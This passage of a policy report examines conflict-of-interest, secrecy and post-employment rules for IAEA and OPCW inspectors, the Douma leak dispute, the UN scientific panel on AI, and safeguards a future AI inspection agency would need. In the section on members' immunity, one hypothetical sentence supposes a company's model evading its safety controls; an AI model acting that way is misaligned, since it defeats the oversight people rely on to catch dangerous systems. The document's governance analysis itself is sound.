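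The more serious ethical problem is that inspectors need to find another job afterwards. Nuclear specialists have few possible employers, and many of these are government bodies or depend on governments, such as regulators, ministries, national laboratories and state-owned power companies. An inspector in her sixth year may want a post at home while she is drafting a report that her government would like softened, or made harsher if it concerns a rival. The Statute would forbid an instruction to change the report, but she doesn't need one to work out what a future employer would prefer. The two-year wait before joining some private companies adds to the pressure by making a government job more important to her.

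Permanent staff also have reasons to be cautious, however. An official who hopes to spend 30 years at the IAEA needs the goodwill of its managers and of the governments that influence senior appointments, while someone who must leave anyway may feel freer to object. Former inspectors also take home detailed knowledge of what the agency expects, which can improve their countries' reporting. The danger of a softened report is inferred from incentives, and neither Sukayri nor Roscher documents an IAEA inspector who changed a finding to get a job.

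On balance, the limit makes most sense for posts that depend on fast-changing techniques and least sense for analysts working on a long and disputed case. The word "normally" allows exceptions, but these create a risk, because an official who wants one has to please whoever can grant it.

### The Confidentiality Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also limits most of its staff to seven years of service. It is independent of the UN and carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites, because many chemicals with peaceful uses can also be used in weapons. Companies worried that inspections would expose their recipes and processes, so the negotiators added an annex on confidentiality.

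Under the Confidentiality Annex, inspectors may ask only for information they need for their task and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may use. Before an employee gets access to confidential information about a country, that country must be given at least 30 days' notice. Inspectors and other staff may not disclose confidential information to unauthorized people, even after they leave their jobs.

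Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The underlying duty in the Annex has no end date, so it still binds former inspectors after the agreement expires. Even so, the agreement gives the OPCW an explicit personal commitment from former staff, which UN lawyers told Sukayri they lacked when they wanted to enforce job restrictions. The agreement covers only secrecy, so former staff can work for any employer as long as they keep the secrets.

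If someone appears to have broken these rules, the procedure is as follows:

1. The Director-General must promptly open an investigation if he sees sufficient indication of a breach, or if a member state alleges one.
2. If the investigation confirms a breach by a staff member, he must impose appropriate punitive and disciplinary measures.
3. If the breach is serious, he may also waive the person's immunity from jurisdiction.
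4. If the breach involves both a member state and the OPCW itself, a special commission appointed by the member states considers the dispute.

The waiver clause is unusual because it links the loss of immunity to one kind of misconduct, leaking confidential information. The Director-General "may" waive immunity but does not have to, even after a grave leak. The Convention also has a more general waiver clause for members of inspection teams, whose immunity during a mission resembles a diplomat's. The test in that clause is close to the UN's.

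If an inspector sold a company's formula to a competitor, the Director-General could waive the inspector's immunity, but a trial would still depend on national law. The company would struggle to recover its losses from the OPCW, which is not liable under the Confidentiality Annex for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The confidentiality commission would not help the company directly either, because it handles disputes between the OPCW and states.

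These rules were designed mainly to protect states and companies from careless or corrupt inspectors, but their best-known test involved inspectors who disagreed with their own organization.

### The Douma inspectors

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were attacking. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which established whether chemical weapons had been used but did not assign blame. In its final report, published in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

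Two months later, an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders at the scene appeared on the internet. It bore the name of Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. This mattered because the rebels in Douma had no aircraft. If Henderson was right, somebody had probably staged the scene. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published a 2018 email in which another member of the mission complained to superiors that a draft report misrepresented the evidence.

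In July 2019, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality, and he presented its results in February 2020. The investigators concluded that two former inspectors, whom they called A (Henderson) and B, had violated their duty to protect confidential information about the Douma investigation.

The OPCW also played down what the two men knew. It said Henderson was never a member of the Fact-Finding Mission, but had helped it collect information at some sites in Douma and then wrote his assessment without authorization and with incomplete information. According to the OPCW, Inspector B belonged to the mission but stayed at its command post in Damascus. He left the organization in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done, and then kept approaching former colleagues about the investigation. Arias said the two were not whistle-blowers,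 but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

Both men rejected this. Henderson said he had been part of the mission and that his engineering work was part of its investigation. In January 2020, shortly before the findings came out, he told an informal meeting of Security Council members that the final report did not reflect the views of the team that had gone to Douma. Inspector B said he had played a central part in drafting the mission's first report. Both described themselves as scientists who had raised their doubts internally and wanted a technical discussion that managers would not allow.

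The inquiry could not settle that argument, because it examined who had handled confidential information and not what had happened to the cylinders. Whether Henderson was right about the cylinders does not determine whether he had good reason to complain about how managers treated his work, or whether he broke his duty of secrecy. The OPCW's confidentiality policy counts an unauthorized disclosure as a breach whatever its intention or consequences, so believing that the public needed to know is no defence.

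In January 2023 another OPCW team, which has the power to assign blame, used stronger evidence on the cylinders and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them, killing 43 people. This finding undermines Henderson's conclusion, but it does not show whether the OPCW dealt fairly with his objections in 2018, before it had this analysis.

### Penalties and appeals after Douma

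The inquiry began after both inspectors had left the OPCW, Inspector B in August 2018 and Henderson in May 2019, so the organisation could no longer demote, suspend or dismiss them. It could still put the findings on record and refuse to rehire them. Rehiring was a real possibility, since each man had left the OPCW once before and returned. If their secrecy agreements followed the Annex, the OPCW could also have tried to enforce the agreements in court until August 2023 for Inspector B and May 2024 for Henderson.

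The Annex also allowed Arias to consider waiving immunity, but a waiver was poorly suited to the case. Some of the alleged conduct may not have had immunity in the first place, because writing an engineering assessment at the OPCW looks like official work but contacting old colleagues after leaving does not. A prosecutor would also have had to show that passing on the information was a crime in his country. And a trial would have drawn attention to the scientific dispute that the OPCW wanted to put behind it.

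The special commission had no obvious role, because the case was between the organization and two individuals. Former staff can take an employment dispute to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization. Its judges can decide whether the OPCW followed its own rules and gave the person a fair chance to respond, but they do not rule on factual questions such as how two gas cylinders reached a rooftop and a bedroom.

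Inspectors need secrecy to do their work. If they could publish internal papers whenever they disagreed with a report, states would have a strong excuse to keep them out, and a government could plant an inspector to discredit findings it disliked. Russia, Syria's ally, used the Douma leaks to attack the OPCW.

But Arias had published the report that the leaked papers criticized, and the system also let him order the inquiry into the leak and decide on penalties. Using independent investigators reduced this conflict of interest but did not remove it, because their task was limited to confidentiality. A separate panel of scientists could have examined the disputed evidence in private, with full access to the files, and recorded any dissent. That would have protected the secrets and given the two inspectors less reason to take their concerns elsewhere.

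## Conflict-of-interest rules for the UN scientific panel on AI

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN set up to assess what researchers know about AI, keep their jobs, and some work for the companies whose products they assess. Inspectors who join the IAEA or the OPCW, by contrast, leave their old employers for several years.

The UN General Assembly established the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Panel must write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add shorter briefs. It summarizes existing research, may not prescribe policy, and does not cover military AI. Governments then discuss the report at a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

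### How the UN chose the members

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and no employee of the UN system may serve. The third revision of the draft resolution added the nationality limit and the ban on UN employees, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

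The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* described the position as unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and António Guterres then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly.

China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the maximum per country. The limit is based on citizenship rather than workplace, and six members from other countries are professors at American universities. The affiliation limit allows two people from the same institution, and both Princeton and ETH Zurich have two. It does not limit the total number of members from industry, so in theory 20 companies could fill all 40 seats.

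### The vote and the dispute over one member

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and did not object on conflict-of-interest grounds.

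Ukraine supported the Panel but raised a conflict of interest involving Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. It had "serious reservations" about him because of his links to Russian institutions. Its representative said he managed a leading state-owned bank. According to his official biography, he is managing director of only one area at Sberbank, "Human-Centric AI". But Sberbank develops language models, so he does work for a company in the field that the Panel assesses.

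The Assembly had no good way to deal with the complaint because it voted on the whole list. A government that objected to one member could only abstain or vote against all 40. No one reported back on whether the UN had examined Neznamov's position and found it acceptable.

### Members' ties to AI companies

According to the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, at least 11 of the 40 members work for, run or helped found a company that develops or uses AI. Seven of these ties are to companies of some size or prominence.

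| Member | Country | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist of Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
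| Jian Wang | China | Founder of Alibaba Cloud, now director of a research laboratory |

Unlike a declaration of interests, these biographies do not list shares, consulting fees or research grants. One, for Haitao Song of China, does not name an employer. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's money would appear only as a professor. This matters because industry pays for much of AI research, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

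The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, shows how these ties could matter. Its summary praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as its first example of a useful application. AlphaFold is an obvious choice, and nothing suggests that Barral pressed for it. But the Panel had published no recusal rules, so readers could not know whether she was supposed to leave that passage to others.

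### How members differ from staff

The preliminary report states that the panel's members are experts on mission, not staff. The Staff Regulations therefore do not apply to them, and they are subject instead to a shorter set of rules, the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002).

| Subject | UN staff | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Outside instructions | Must refuse them | Must refuse them in their Panel work |
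| Other jobs | Need approval | May keep them if they are compatible with the Panel's work |
| Stake in a business that could benefit from their UN role | Forbidden; they must sell it or withdraw from the matter | The same |
| Gifts, honours and outside pay | Almost nothing from governments | Nothing for work done as part of their UN functions |
| Financial disclosure statement | Yearly for senior and financially sensitive posts | Only if the Secretary-General asks |
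| Later jobs | Waiting periods for procurement staff | No waiting period |
| Penalties | Nine measures, up to dismissal | A reprimand or the end of the appointment |

Panel members make the same written promise as staff not to take instructions from governments or anyone else outside the UN, but it is harder for them to keep. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Both have to ignore their governments' wishes on the panel while working with those governments elsewhere. Employees of Google or Microsoft are in a similar position, except that their employer can also dismiss them.

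Recusal is also harder for Panel members than for a procurement officer, who can hand one supplier's bid to a colleague. The Panel covers the whole AI industry, so almost any chapter could affect the value of a member's shares in an AI company, and a member who withdrew from all those chapters would have little left to do. Recusal could still work for narrower passages, such as a comparison of particular companies' safety tests.

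The regulations ban "remuneration from any Government or non-governmental source" for activities that are part of a member's official functions. The UN does not pay Panel members, so their employers presumably pay them on the days they spend drafting. Read literally, the ban could therefore cover an ordinary salary from Meta or a university. The UN almost certainly does not intend this, because it would disqualify most of the Panel, but the official commentary does not address the point.

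### Immunity for members

Section 22 of the 1946 Convention gives members immunity for their work on the Panel. If a member wrote in a Panel report that a company's model had evaded its safety controls, and the company sued her for defamation, the Secretary-General could declare that she had written the passage in the course of her mission, and after the Cumaraswamy opinion a court would have little room to disagree.

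If she made the same accusation in a speech for her employer, a competitor of that company, she would have no immunity. Other statements would be harder to classify as protected or unprotected, because members may also speak publicly outside their panel role. At the press conference on 1 July, the co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, interrupted an answer to say that she was no longer speaking as co-chair, according to a United Nations transcript. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said they were both active in policy discussions outside the UN. Panel members may do this as long as it does not reflect badly on their impartiality, while a staff member would have much less freedom to do so.

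Under the 2002 regulations, when the Secretary-General decides whether to waive a member's immunity, he should inform the body that appointed the member, here the General Assembly, and may take its views into account. If a company bribed a member to remove a paragraph, prosecutors would face the same question as in Bahel's case, whether the conduct was official, and would probably request a waiver to be safe.

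### Who checks the disclosures

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest as part of their nomination and, if appointed, throughout their term. The first draft mentioned disclosure only at nomination, judging by the text quoted in comments from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which welcomed the clause.

The resolution requires every Panel member to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the Financial Disclosure Programme covers only selected staff. But staff in the programme list their assets and outside roles, and a reviewer checks these for conflicts. Panel members must identify conflicts themselves, so a member who believes that her shares do not affect her judgement might leave them out. The duty also does not apply to the outside experts whom the Panel may consult informally.

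Neither the resolution nor the UN's FAQ names anyone who reviews the disclosures. The three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates may have looked at them in 2025, but the duty to disclose continues until 2029. Under the 2002 regulations, the Secretary-General or the appointing authority judges whether a conflict exists. Neither is well placed to do so, because the Secretary-General recommended all 40 members and the General Assembly, which appointed them, consists of governments, some of which would have political reasons to find a conflict or to overlook one.

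Guterres told the Panel's first meeting in March 2026 that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help keep its advice impartial (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). He left it to the members to establish their working methods. According to Oweke, governments had been unable to agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Member states adopt the conflict-of-interest policies of the UN's scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, but the AI Panel has to write its own, so members with ties to companies help decide how strict the rules on such ties should be.

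Britain asked the members at their appointment to publish their operating procedures. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticized it for containing no declarations of members' interests. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. Their complaint was that the public had to take its independence on trust, although other bodies had shown several ways to avoid that:

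- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues want the AI Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules. Publication would probably do more to expose omissions, since former colleagues and journalists could compare the declarations with what they know. The panel also needs a committee, because publishing a conflict does not settle what the member should do about it. Some members may have good reasons to keep details of their wealth private, but they could name the companies without giving amounts.

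The Panel's funding is only slightly more transparent. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public, and the preliminary report names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues' article disclosed more about its connections. Virginia Dignum stated that she had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the editors stated that Omidyar had also funded their website.

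### The earlier High-level Advisory Body

The High-level Advisory Body on AI worked for Guterres for 12 months from October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Like the Panel's members, they served in a personal capacity, but many held more powerful positions.

The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, as one of the body's two co-chairs. Its members also included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and Sony's chief technology officer. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and officials from Germany, Singapore and South Korea were members too. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology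 envoy, was also a member and now coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

The Panel's rules exclude UN employees, so Gill could not have been a member. Ministers and company executives are allowed. The Panel has no minister or OpenAI executive because none was selected, and that could change in 2029.

The Advisory Body's task also made its members' interests a greater concern. Its report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended what governments should do about AI, so executives helped write proposals for governing their own industry. The Panel may only describe the evidence, which leaves a company less to gain from a friendly member, but the company could still benefit because governments may regulate the risks the Panel describes.

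### Should company employees be members?

The best argument for including people from AI companies is that much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside those companies. At the press conference, Ressa said that 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025 came from the private sector, and Bengio added that companies were using internal models unavailable to anyone else. A panel of only professors might miss problems that company researchers see every day. United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific panels of this kind draw on private-sector insight in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

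Excluding employees would also be a crude way to secure independence. A professor with a large industry grant may have as much to lose as a salaried researcher, and some conflicts have little to do with money. Tucker and colleagues noted that the report's focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity but wanted the Panel to explain how it chose its topics.

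The argument against appointing company employees is that serving in a personal capacity does not by itself make them independent. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology firms, and noted that some of those firms had been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. An employee who had seen this happen might soften a sentence without being asked. Employees' inside knowledge may also be of limited use to the Panel, because they have usually promised to keep it secret.

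The Panel works by broad consensus, so four of its 40 members can have more influence together than they would in a vote. No member had to endorse every point, so nobody had a formal veto, but a small group that holds out can still get a finding weakened. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation.

The Panel could get most of the benefit at less risk by consulting company researchers without making them members, which the resolution already allows. The researchers could correct technical mistakes and explain their companies' tests, and the members would decide what to write. The Panel would need to publish the consultants' names and interests, since the disclosure duty does not cover consultants. A rule that current members may comment on passages about their employers but not draft them would be a reasonable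 start.

### Would the rules be enough for inspections or licences?

At the press conference, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. The US government had just let Anthropic restore two models after forcing it to disable them for 18 days. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

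The Panel's conflict-of-interest rules would be far too weak for an AI inspection body, if one existed. They are tolerable for a panel that writes assessments because readers can check its sources, other scientists can publish rebuttals, and no company needs its permission. An inspector's decision could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and would often be based on secret evidence.

Part-time service would become the biggest problem. A Google DeepMind researcher could not fairly decide on a licence for Google, or on one for OpenAI, because refusing OpenAI would help her employer. She would have to withdraw from nearly every important case. If she inspected OpenAI's unreleased models, she would return to her own laboratory knowing what she had seen, even if she had a duty to keep it secret. The rules also would not stop her from taking a job with a company she had just inspected.

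The Panel's penalties would also be inadequate. Losing an unpaid seat may be a serious punishment for a scientist who values her reputation, but it would not deter someone who had been promised a fortune by a company. And without a named reviewer, the conflict might never be discovered.

The European Union applies a stricter rule to its own scientific panel on AI, which only advises the authorities that enforce the EU's AI law, for example on which models pose a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission invited applications for a planned panel of 60 experts, all of whom must remain independent of any AI provider. Barral, Nickel and Abebe Tadesse therefore could not serve on the EU's panel while they work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, although the UN lets them help write its global assessment.

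## What an international AI agency would need to add

An agency that could inspect frontier AI developers or license their models would need rules at least as strict as those for the EU's advisory panel. It would have to apply them to full-time staff who come from those companies and may want to go back. No such agency exists, but if governments set one up, they would probably start from existing bodies' rules, which differ a good deal.

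| People | What they disclose | Who checks | Limits after leaving | Who can punish them | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN procurement officers | Yearly financial statement | Outside firm; about 5% of filers must supply documents | Secrecy; one-year ban on jobs with suppliers they dealt with | Secretary-General, while they are staff | Official acts, also after leaving |
| UN Assistant Secretaries-General and above | The same, plus a declaration before appointment | Outside firm and Ethics Office | Secrecy; job ban only if they took part in procurement | Secretary-General, while they are staff | Diplomatic immunity in office, then official acts only |
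| IAEA inspectors | Yearly declaration of interest | IAEA's own staff | Secrecy; two-year wait before joining some vendors | Director General, while they are staff | Official acts |
| OPCW inspectors | Nothing under the Confidentiality Annex | Not applicable | Secrecy, with a signed agreement for the first five years | Director-General, while they are staff | Similar to a diplomat's during inspections |
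| Members of the UN scientific panel on AI | All conflicts of interest, throughout their term | No named reviewer | No waiting period | The UN, by reprimand or removal | Words and acts for the Panel, also afterwards |

National courts can also punish all of these people, once immunity has been waived where necessary. None of the bodies has a reliable way to find shares an official chose not to disclose, and none has an effective penalty for a former official who takes a forbidden job.

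### What the published proposals contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The agreement would create a technical body under a Director-General to track AI chips and monitor the training of large models. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. This improves on the UN Charter, which has no procedure for removing a Secretary-General. But the Council acts by consensus, so either government could probably keep a compromised Director-General in office.

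The draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and lets them pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A developer's secrets could therefore reach a foreign government through official channels, even if every inspector were discreet.

Some of the inspectors would not be international civil servants. Training runs above a certain size would need written approval from inspectors who represent the United States and China, and who would presumably take instructions from their governments. For inspections of suspected sites, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the team. This protects states from hostile inspectors, but it also puts pressure on inspectors that a financial disclosure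 form would not reveal, because one who embarrassed a government once might never get its approval again.

A related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies more on the agency's own staff. Under its *Article X*, agency officials carry out these inspections, though both countries must still approve them. Under *Article XIII*, agency officials also test the models. The Director-General may share detailed information with the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An evaluator who thought the Director-General was suppressing a warning would have no right to share it with the public, a situation similar to the dispute over the Douma inspectors.

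In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the articles on the agency's organs, research controls and inspections contain no rules on inspectors' shares, former employers or later jobs, and they do not mention immunity. They suggest monitoring where people who used to work on restricted AI research are employed, so the agency might know more about the careers of outside researchers than about those of its own former staff.

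To limit conflicts of interest among private auditors of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that nobody who leads an audit should directly own shares in the company under review, and that everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. It also calls for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

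*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses who should choose an AI company's auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their securities from one credit rating agency to another until they got the rating they wanted. To prevent this with AI, the paper proposes that companies pay into a compulsory fund and that a committee assign the auditors. Committee members would disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw where necessary. A company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict but could not choose a friendlier one. These proposals do not need rules on functional immunity, because private auditors do not have it.

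There is probably time to fill these gaps. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, does not mention an AI agency. Supporters are more hopeful, and one 2025 proposal described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would have the United States and China start negotiating at once and create an initial agency by 2028. The paper also warns that AI companies could capture such a body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections of data centres as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until 13 years after its founding. The IAEA did not have an ethics office until 61 years after its founding. An AI agency would do better to have its staff rules ready before its first inspection.

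### An evaluator with $2 million in shares

Suppose the agency adopts the UN's current staff rules unchanged and hires a model evaluator at grade P-4. She tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, and her findings help determine whether companies may release them. She used to work for a frontier AI developer and still owns $2 million of its shares, which do not trade on a stock exchange. Three years later she returns to the developer.

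When she arrives, she has to file a financial disclosure statement only if the head of her entity designates her, and at P-4 she gets no review before appointment. She must report the conflict to her head of office, but if she doesn't, no routine procedure will reveal the shares.

Designating her would help only partly. The form would not show how large her stake was. The reviewer would probably advise her to sell the shares or withdraw from the developer's cases. She may be unable to sell quickly, because the company is private. If she withdrew from its cases, she would spend her time testing its rivals' models, and a harsh finding about a rival could raise the value of her shares.

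Now suppose she does test her old employer's model, her report is favourable, and the shares rise by 5 per cent:

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

A P-4 official earns between $109,324 and $141,407 a year before deductions. The rise would be worth 71 to 91 per cent of her salary, although she could not spend it until she sold. A rise of 5.5 per cent would exceed a year's pay at the lowest step.

She can leave just as easily. Testing models is not procurement, so the UN's one-year ban does not cover her and she can start at the developer the next day. She must still keep its rivals' secrets, but the agency has no good way to check whether she does. Her immunity continues after she leaves, so a rival that believes she failed its model to help her old employer cannot sue her over the report without a waiver.

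Even if she was honest, rival developers and their governments would have good reason to doubt her findings, and under the Standards of Conduct that is enough for a conflict of interest.

### Seven possible additions

Most of the rules that would close these gaps have a partial precedent.

| Addition | Closest precedent | Untested part |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by function | UNICEF's heads of country sub-offices file whatever their grade | Having developers confirm who owns their shares |
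| Rules for shares that are hard to sell | UN advice to sell or withdraw | Fixing the value of the shares when the person joins |
| Coverage of seconded staff and consultants | UNDP's disclosure programme includes people on service contracts | The same job limits for people on loan |
| Contract clauses backed by deferred pay | OPCW secrecy agreements; EU pension deductions | Holding back pay to enforce a waiting period |
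| Hiring limits on developers | UNICEF's rule for its suppliers | Applying the rule to companies that sell the agency nothing |
| Waiver by someone other than the executive head | The IAEA's Director General consults its Board where appropriate | A decision by independent judges |
| National criminal laws | US penalties for leaking nuclear secrets | A treaty duty to prosecute agency staff |

### Disclosure by function

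The agency could require a financial disclosure statement from everyone who tests models, assigns the tests, edits the findings or sees confidential results. A P-2 who runs the tests may have more influence on a finding than a director in charge of buildings. The form should ask for the approximate value of each holding, any stock the person will receive later and any promise of a job.

Several organizations already consider more than grade when deciding who must file a financial disclosure, according to Sukayri. All of the Inter-American Development Bank's roughly 2,000 staff file, as do consultants in certain functions. The UN's internal investigators sign a declaration before each new investigation. An AI agency could require the same of its evaluators before each evaluation, since their conflicts of interest depend on whose model they are testing.

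A dishonest evaluator could still omit important interests from a financial disclosure, as Vanshelboim did. But an AI agency would have an unusual way to check, because a private company knows who owns most of its shares. Each developer could be required to confirm whether anyone on the agency's staff list holds its shares or options. A developer that wanted a friendly evaluator might lie, but it would risk losing its licence. The check would miss shares that an evaluator held through an investment fund or a relative.

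A public register would add another check. Rival developers would have a strong reason to study it, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a procedure they could use to object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest. Some would object just to cause delay, so the agency would need a quick way to reject weak complaints.

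The cost should be bearable. UNESCO's ethics adviser quoted $300 per statement in 2017. At that price, reviewing statements from 200 people would cost $60,000 a year.

### Shares that are hard to sell

Banning evaluators from owning shares in any developer would be the simplest rule, but it would shut out many of the people the agency most needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding every expert with such shares could leave too few auditors, and notes that former employees of private companies find it hard to sell their shares quickly. A blind trust would not help such an evaluator, who would know what was in it, and the trustee could not easily sell the shares either.

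The paper suggests that people who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task, while someone without shares leads the audit and takes responsibility for it. The leader might be in charge in name only, while the former employee does the real work. Requiring leaders to sign their findings should make this less likely. Such signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

If the agency needed the shareholder herself as a leader, it could fix the value of her shares on the day she joined. An independent trustee would take over the shares and owe her that amount, $2 million in this example. If the shares later sold for $2.6 million, the trust would keep the extra $600,000. If they sold for only $1.4 million, the trust would make up the difference. Neither a favourable nor a harsh report would then change what she received.

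The trust would be taking a real risk, though, because shares in AI companies may well fall together, and with 50 such evaluators it would have guaranteed $100 million. The agency should not own the trust, because it would profit whenever the companies it inspected did well. The developer should not buy the shares either, since a generous price would be a gift to the person about to test its models. The developer might have to consent to the transfer, and an independent expert would have to value the shares. This arrangement is expensive, so it makes sense only for a few people whom the agency cannot replace.

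Small indirect holdings are a separate matter. An evaluator whose pension fund owns a little of every large company could reasonably keep it.

### Seconded staff and consultants

Governments and companies would offer to lend experts to the agency. Sukayri found that UNDP had included people on service contracts in its disclosure programme since 2002, and that the World Health Organization required declarations from outside experts who advised it. An AI agency could go further and apply the same disclosure, secrecy and job rules to everyone who sees a model or its test results, whoever pays them.

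Staff on loan also need protection from the employer they will return to. The agency could pay their salaries itself and keep them away from any case involving that employer. The employer could also promise in writing not to ask them for information. The promise would be hard to enforce against a ministry, but staff could cite it if the ministry asked.

Such calls are a realistic worry. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at a US centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An official on loan to a UN agency would have to refuse such a request, but might find that hard if it came from people who would soon decide on her next job.

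An agency could avoid much of this by refusing secondments. It would then depend entirely on people willing to leave their employers for good, which may be impractical in its first years. Seconded experts could do technical work in the meantime and leave the final findings to permanent staff.

### Contract clauses backed by deferred pay

The agency could write a one-year waiting period into each evaluator's contract and withhold part of her pay until that year ended. If it withheld 20 per cent of the lowest P-4 salary for three years, she would receive about $66,000 at the end of the waiting period.

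The main benefit is that the agency would not have to sue a former official who broke the rule, because it would already have the money. The official would have to bring the claim, and the UN's employment tribunals could hear it.

But $66,000 is less than she would gain from a 5 per cent rise in her shares, and a developer determined to hire her could reimburse her. The agency would therefore need to combine deferred pay with a ban on such reimbursements. Deferred pay would work best on people with modest outside wealth, because the money matters to them.

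Deferring pay would also make the agency's pay look even worse to recruits. The agency could avoid this by paying the deferred money on top of the normal salary, as compensation for the waiting period. This would also address one of the UN organizations' objections to Sukayri's clauses. If 200 evaluators each stayed seven years, about 29 would leave each year. Paying each leaver a full year's salary at the top P-4 step would cost around $4 million annually, a small sum for an agency that could delay products worth billions.

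### Hiring limits on developers

Rules could bar developers from hiring, paying or promising shares to anyone who had tested their models in the previous year. Developers would also have to tell the agency whenever they hired one of its former staff. This would deal with the monitoring problem that defeated the UN's own restrictions, because developers would report the hires themselves.

UNICEF can impose a rule like this because suppliers want its business. An AI agency would buy little from developers, so it would need another form of pressure, such as the power to suspend a licence. Without that power, member states would have to pass laws binding the companies within their borders. Companies in countries outside the treaty could ignore the rule.

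There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator might test all of them within a year. A ban on working for any company she had tested would then keep her out of the whole frontier industry. It would be fairer to limit the ban to companies whose models she had signed findings on, and the agency could assign evaluators so that none signs findings on every developer.

An evaluator who expects a large salary from the company after a twelve-month wait still has a reason to please it. The wait weakens the temptation by making the reward less certain and her inside knowledge more out of date. A longer ban would weaken it further, but would also do more harm to her career.

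### Would strict rules drive experts away?

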